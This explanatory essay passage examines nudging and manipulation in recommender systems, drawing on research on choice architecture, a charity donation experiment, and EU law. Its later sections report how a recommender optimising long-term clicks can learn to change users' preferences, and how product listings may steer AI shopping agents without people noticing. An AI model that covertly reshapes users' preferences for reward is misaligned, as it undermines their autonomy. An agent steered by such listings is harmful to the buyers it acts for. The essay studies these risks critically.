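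Published studies may also overstate how well nudges work, because researchers are more likely to publish a study of a nudge that worked than of one that did not. In nudge research generally, researchers disagree about how much of the average effect would remain after correcting for this bias, and some argue that very little would. Forberger and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 62 percent of nudges had a statistically significant effect, but that figure is subject to the same bias because it comes from published studies.

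This means we can't treat nine out of 11 as the chance that the next nudge in a recommender system will work. Small samples make the problem worse, because a study with 50 people in each group reaches significance only if it observes a large difference. Published successes will therefore tend to overstate a nudge's effect. Large effects such as the hybrid nudge's are less likely to be flukes, but studies still need to replicate them with a new comparison group and real meals.

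## When steering a choice becomes manipulation

Jesse and Jannach's hybrid nudge included an invented popularity figure. This did little harm in an experiment, but on a real recipe site the same figure would be a false statement to customers.

Jesse and Jannach write little in their survey about where acceptable steering ends. They explain that ethics is not their main subject and cite Meske and Potthoff's view that researchers had reached no consensus on it. They remark that providers may act in their own interest and that one can regard airlines' preselected extras as manipulation, but they don't define the term.

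Some researchers distinguish nudging from persuasion on ethical grounds. Karlsen and Andersen consider removing options more common, and more acceptable, in persuasion. But B. J. Fogg's widely used definition of persuasive technology excludes coercion and deception, so persuasion has ethical limits too. Jesse and Jannach treat nudging and persuasion as overlapping, so their catalogue includes "using visuals to deceit", which means making an option stand out through an optical illusion. Fogg's definition would exclude this even if the illusion served a good cause.

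Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, are more concerned about filtering than Jesse and Jannach. They argue that one could call a recommender system's power coercive if people depend on the system for their options and it hides some of them to meet its own objectives. A job site that dominates its market might have a lot of this power, while a recipe site has little because people can find recipes elsewhere.

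### If no list is neutral

Jesse and Jannach take from Schneider and colleagues the point that no way of presenting options is entirely neutral. Thaler and Sunstein use the same idea to defend nudging. Their argument has four steps:

1. Options have to appear in some order and some form.
2. Order and form predictably affect what people choose.
3. So whoever designs the screen influences people's choices, even without meaning to.
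4. So the designer might as well use this influence to make people better off.

The first three steps are hard to dispute for a system that ranks things. The fourth needs a further premise about whose interests should count. A shop has to list some backpack first, but it doesn't have to be the most profitable one. The fact that any ranking influences buyers doesn't by itself justify steering them for the shop's benefit.

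The argument also hardly applies to explicit nudges, such as a green border, a decoy or a popularity figure. A list has to have an order, but it doesn't need any of these, so a designer who adds one needs a separate justification.

Defenders of nudging can reply that an influence is acceptable if it benefits people, works openly and is easy to refuse. These conditions rule out a lot, including most hidden selling, but benefit alone doesn't settle whether an influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use the example of organ donation, where an opt-out default greatly increases registrations because people rarely change it. They note that one could call this beneficial manipulation, or argue that it is still harmful because it replaces people's own deliberation.

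### Three accounts and four cases

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decision that exploits a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected their choice. Persuasion offers reasons and coercion removes acceptable alternatives, but both happen in the open. Deception is a kind of manipulation because creating a false belief is one way to steer someone without their knowledge.

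On this account, only some nudges are manipulative. Susser and colleagues don't object to nutrition labels, which help people reflect. They call placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria "plausibly manipulative" because it exploits a bias outside people's awareness, but they add that a large enough benefit might still justify it. The order of a recommendation list is similarly borderline, because users know that the site ranks items but may not know how strongly the ranking affects them.

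Sunstein has a different test, quoted in *Designing Digital Choice Architecture* (Bergram, 2024). He considers an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. By this test, even something in plain view, such as a countdown clock beside an offer, can be manipulative.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They describe four things that a definition for AI systems might include:

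- Incentives: whether influencing people would improve the system's score in training.
- Intent: whether the system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve its objective.
- Covertness: how far people are unaware of what the system is trying to change.
- Harm: whether people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

They find problems with all four. To measure harm, for example, researchers need to know how a person would have changed without the system. People's views shift anyway, and it isn't clear whether to compare a news feed with a random feed, a chronological one or no feed at all.

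The table applies these ideas to four nudges. People designed all of them, so the system's own incentives and intent play no part yet.

| Nudge | What may stay hidden | Does it engage reflection? | Possible harm to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lighter choice" label on a recipe | Little, if the label is true | Yes, it gives a reason | A duller dinner |
| A shop's "choice" badge | Why the shop picked the product | Only if customers know the criteria | A worse or more expensive product |
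| A decoy option | Why the option is there | Hardly | Spending more than planned |
| Invented "90% of other people liked this" | That the figure is false | Only with false evidence | A choice based on a false belief |

The label and the invented figure are easy to judge. A true label openly gives people a reason, although its green border may attract some clicks regardless of that reason. The 90 percent line is deceptive because the figure is invented, even though everyone can read it.

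The decoy is harder to judge. Nothing on the crowdfunding page was false, but few backers would have worked out why it offered the hardcover alone, so the decoy fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation well. If manipulation also required harm, whether the decoy was manipulative would depend on whether the backers were glad of the extra book.

Whether the badge manipulates customers depends on why the shop chose the product, which they can't see. If the shop chose it for its price and ratings, the badge is useful advice, but if it chose it for its profit margin, customers are mistaking a sales pitch for advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. To avoid manipulation in this sense, a provider would have to disclose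 its purpose as well as the fact that it is recommending something.

### Feeling manipulated

Jesse and Jannach observe at the end of their research agenda that no paper they reviewed had investigated whether participants felt manipulated or coerced. They advise researchers to always check for this.

Bergram did so in a charity experiment for a dissertation at the University of Neuchâtel. The 794 participants from the United Kingdom earned up to £1 and could give up to 20 percent of it to the International Committee of the Red Cross. Each saw one of eight donation screens, which used none, some or all of three nudges. One nudge preselected the highest amount, another labelled it "popular", and the third put the lower amounts behind an extra click.

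Only the extra click had a clear effect by itself. Half of the participants who faced it gave the maximum, compared with 28 percent of those who saw no nudge. With all three nudges, 63 percent gave the maximum.

People who saw nudges also felt more manipulated, with a median rating of 3.33 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.00 for people who saw none. The gap was wider when people rated how much the design threatened their freedom to choose, at 4.25 compared with 2.25. The preselected amount on its own seemed to bother people least. Bergram summarises three earlier experiments by Michaelsen and colleagues with a similar result, in which defaults did not reduce people's sense of autonomy even when the researchers disclosed them.

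In three of the four versions with the extra click, people who gave less than the maximum felt a greater threat to their freedom than those who gave the maximum. They also felt more manipulated, but part of that difference disappears after correcting for the number of comparisons. A charity that surveyed only its most generous donors would therefore have underestimated these reactions.

These results weaken the defence that people could easily refuse. Refusing took one more click, yet that click changed many decisions and annoyed people. Clicks are also a poor measure of difficulty, because refusing was not easy for anyone who missed the button. One participant objected that the design relied on people not working out how to change the amount.

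Feeling manipulated is also different from being manipulated in Susser and colleagues' sense. Participants could complain about the extra click because they had noticed it, but people don't complain about an influence they don't notice, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that a site hasn't influenced their choices. People in the recipe experiments, for example, could judge the dish they had chosen but couldn't compare it with the one they would have chosen from a different screen.

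Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people directly whether a system changed their behaviour also has a drawback, because the question itself can encourage a yes. It may be better to explain the nudge afterwards and ask whether people stand by their choice. Bergram did something similar by reminding participants of their donation and letting them change it. Only 27 people (3.4 percent) changed it, and the type of nudge made no detectable difference. Those 27 had felt more manipulated than the rest. With at most 20 pence at stake, many others may not have thought a change worth the trouble.

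### When the system learns whom to nudge

Bergram assigned nudges at random. Jesse and Jannach see untapped potential in "smart nudges", which would tailor both the mechanism and its design to the individual user and the situation. They point out that this requires more information about what the user is doing at the time.

On a recipe site, such a system might find that one user responds to photos, another to popularity figures, and a third accepts almost any suggestion late in the evening. It could use the third user's tiredness to suggest a quick, healthy meal or to sell an expensive takeaway. Susser and colleagues mention a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook claimed it had never used this information to target advertisements at them.

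A system can also learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Susser and colleagues' definition requires intent, so it doesn't clearly cover this case, which is the main concern of Carroll and colleagues. In their simple model, the system recommends something, the user responds, and the system receives a reward, such as a click. The recommendation may also change the user slightly, which affects how they respond next time. A system that optimises the sum of its rewards over many steps can therefore gain by changing its users.

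Suppose a recipe site recommends one dish a day to someone with varied tastes, who clicks on 30 percent of the recommendations. Over 360 days, that makes 108 clicks. If the site instead recommends only creamy pasta for the first 30 days, the user clicks on just 20 percent of these dishes but gradually comes to prefer them. The user then clicks on 50 percent for the rest of the year, which brings the total to 171. Optimising for clicks over the whole year would favour this strategy despite the worse first month, while optimising only for the next click would not.

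A system with an incentive to manipulate people won't necessarily do so, because it may lack the data or training to learn how. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that social media systems have learned to promote clickbait and angry posts, which companies then had to push down. They consider this only partial evidence because supply and demand could also explain why such posts spread. In 2023 several platforms seemed to be considering longer-term measures of success, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that these measures would give systems more opportunity to change people gradually, which is harder to detect.

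Removing every incentive to influence people is not a good solution either. A program that selects maths exercises, for example, is useful only if it changes what students know.

Language models can adapt the wording of a nudge as well as its timing. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a system that encourages people to save energy at home. The system is designed to use signals such as clicks, hesitation and facial expressions to estimate how attentive users are, how carefully they are thinking and how ready they are to change. It then writes a nudge to match, and a separate component checks the nudge against ethical and legal rules before the user sees it.

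The separate check is sensible, but Santilli and colleagues tested the system with only 15 users, too few to show that it reliably stops manipulation. The check would probably catch a false claim more easily than a true message sent when the user was too tired to think about it. One of the software architects who reviewed the design worried that an update to the language model could change how it classifies people.

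Some nudges now work on software instead of people. When someone asks an AI agent to find a backpack, the agent may read the shop's pages and choose one. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, examined over six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They measured how well a language model could predict from a listing's text whether an AI agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, this predictability rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40 percent of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in how useful the text was to them.

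The result suggests that listings are changing in ways that affect agents and that people don't notice. It does not show that sellers did this deliberately. Nor does it show that agents selected more products, since the measure also rises when a text makes it easier to predict that an agent will reject something. Frey and Ethayarajh also cite experiments in which agents were more susceptible than humans to nudges meant for humans. If such a nudge leads an agent to choose a worse backpack, the buyer is unlikely to find out, because they never saw the page.

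### What EU law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when further conditions are met. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

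The same article prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban again applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Steering a tired adult towards macaroni would rarely meet these conditions.

The word "purposefully" is hard to apply when a system has learned a technique by itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the act was still a draft, proposes distinguishing a systematic pattern of manipulation that produces an outcome from behaviour that is manipulative by chance. This interpretation does not require human-like reasoning.

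Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions, even if no significant harm results. It applies to services that publish content for their users, such as marketplaces and social networks, but not to a shop that sells only its own goods. It also exempts small companies and practices already covered by EU data protection law or the rules on unfair commercial practices. The rules on commercial practices prohibit misleading claims that are likely to affect a purchase, so they are more likely than Article 25 to prohibit a shop from inventing a popularity figure.

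Two other articles deal with recommender systems directly. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, and any options users have for changing them. Article 38 applies to very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. This lets people refuse personalised steering, but it doesn't give them a neutral list, since even a list sorted by popularity favours whatever is at the top.

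The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative design and unfair personalisation in consumer services. The Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme, and the act is not yet law.

### Who sets the goal

These laws are mainly meant to prevent harm. In *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024) want researchers to build systems whose main purpose is to benefit society. In their example, one social media site limits hateful posts after its own system has promoted them, while another sets out to reduce polarisation, for instance by balancing political viewpoints. They see no reason why the second site couldn't also make money.

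They found examples in health, education and environmental protection, but complained that most research still tests new algorithms on old data. They found no user studies among 65 papers on recommender systems presented at a leading conference between 2022 and 2024. Without such studies, researchers can't tell whether a system meant to do good actually does.

Even when a system steers users for a good purpose, there is also the question of who decides what is good. Jannach and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends courses to students. It could improve their grades by suggesting easy courses, although harder ones might serve them better in the long run. For individual goals, they recommend asking users what they want instead of inferring it only from their behaviour.

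Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. Platforms could also ask later whether people approve of how they themselves have changed. On a recipe site, someone who had asked for help eating less fat would have agreed to the green labels and could switch them off.

This works less well when the goal concerns society as a whole. A user may not want a site to broaden their political views, and Jannach and colleagues note that showing people more diverse content can sometimes make polarisation worse. Providers may also dislike the answers they get, since a platform funded by advertising loses money when it helps someone spend less time there.
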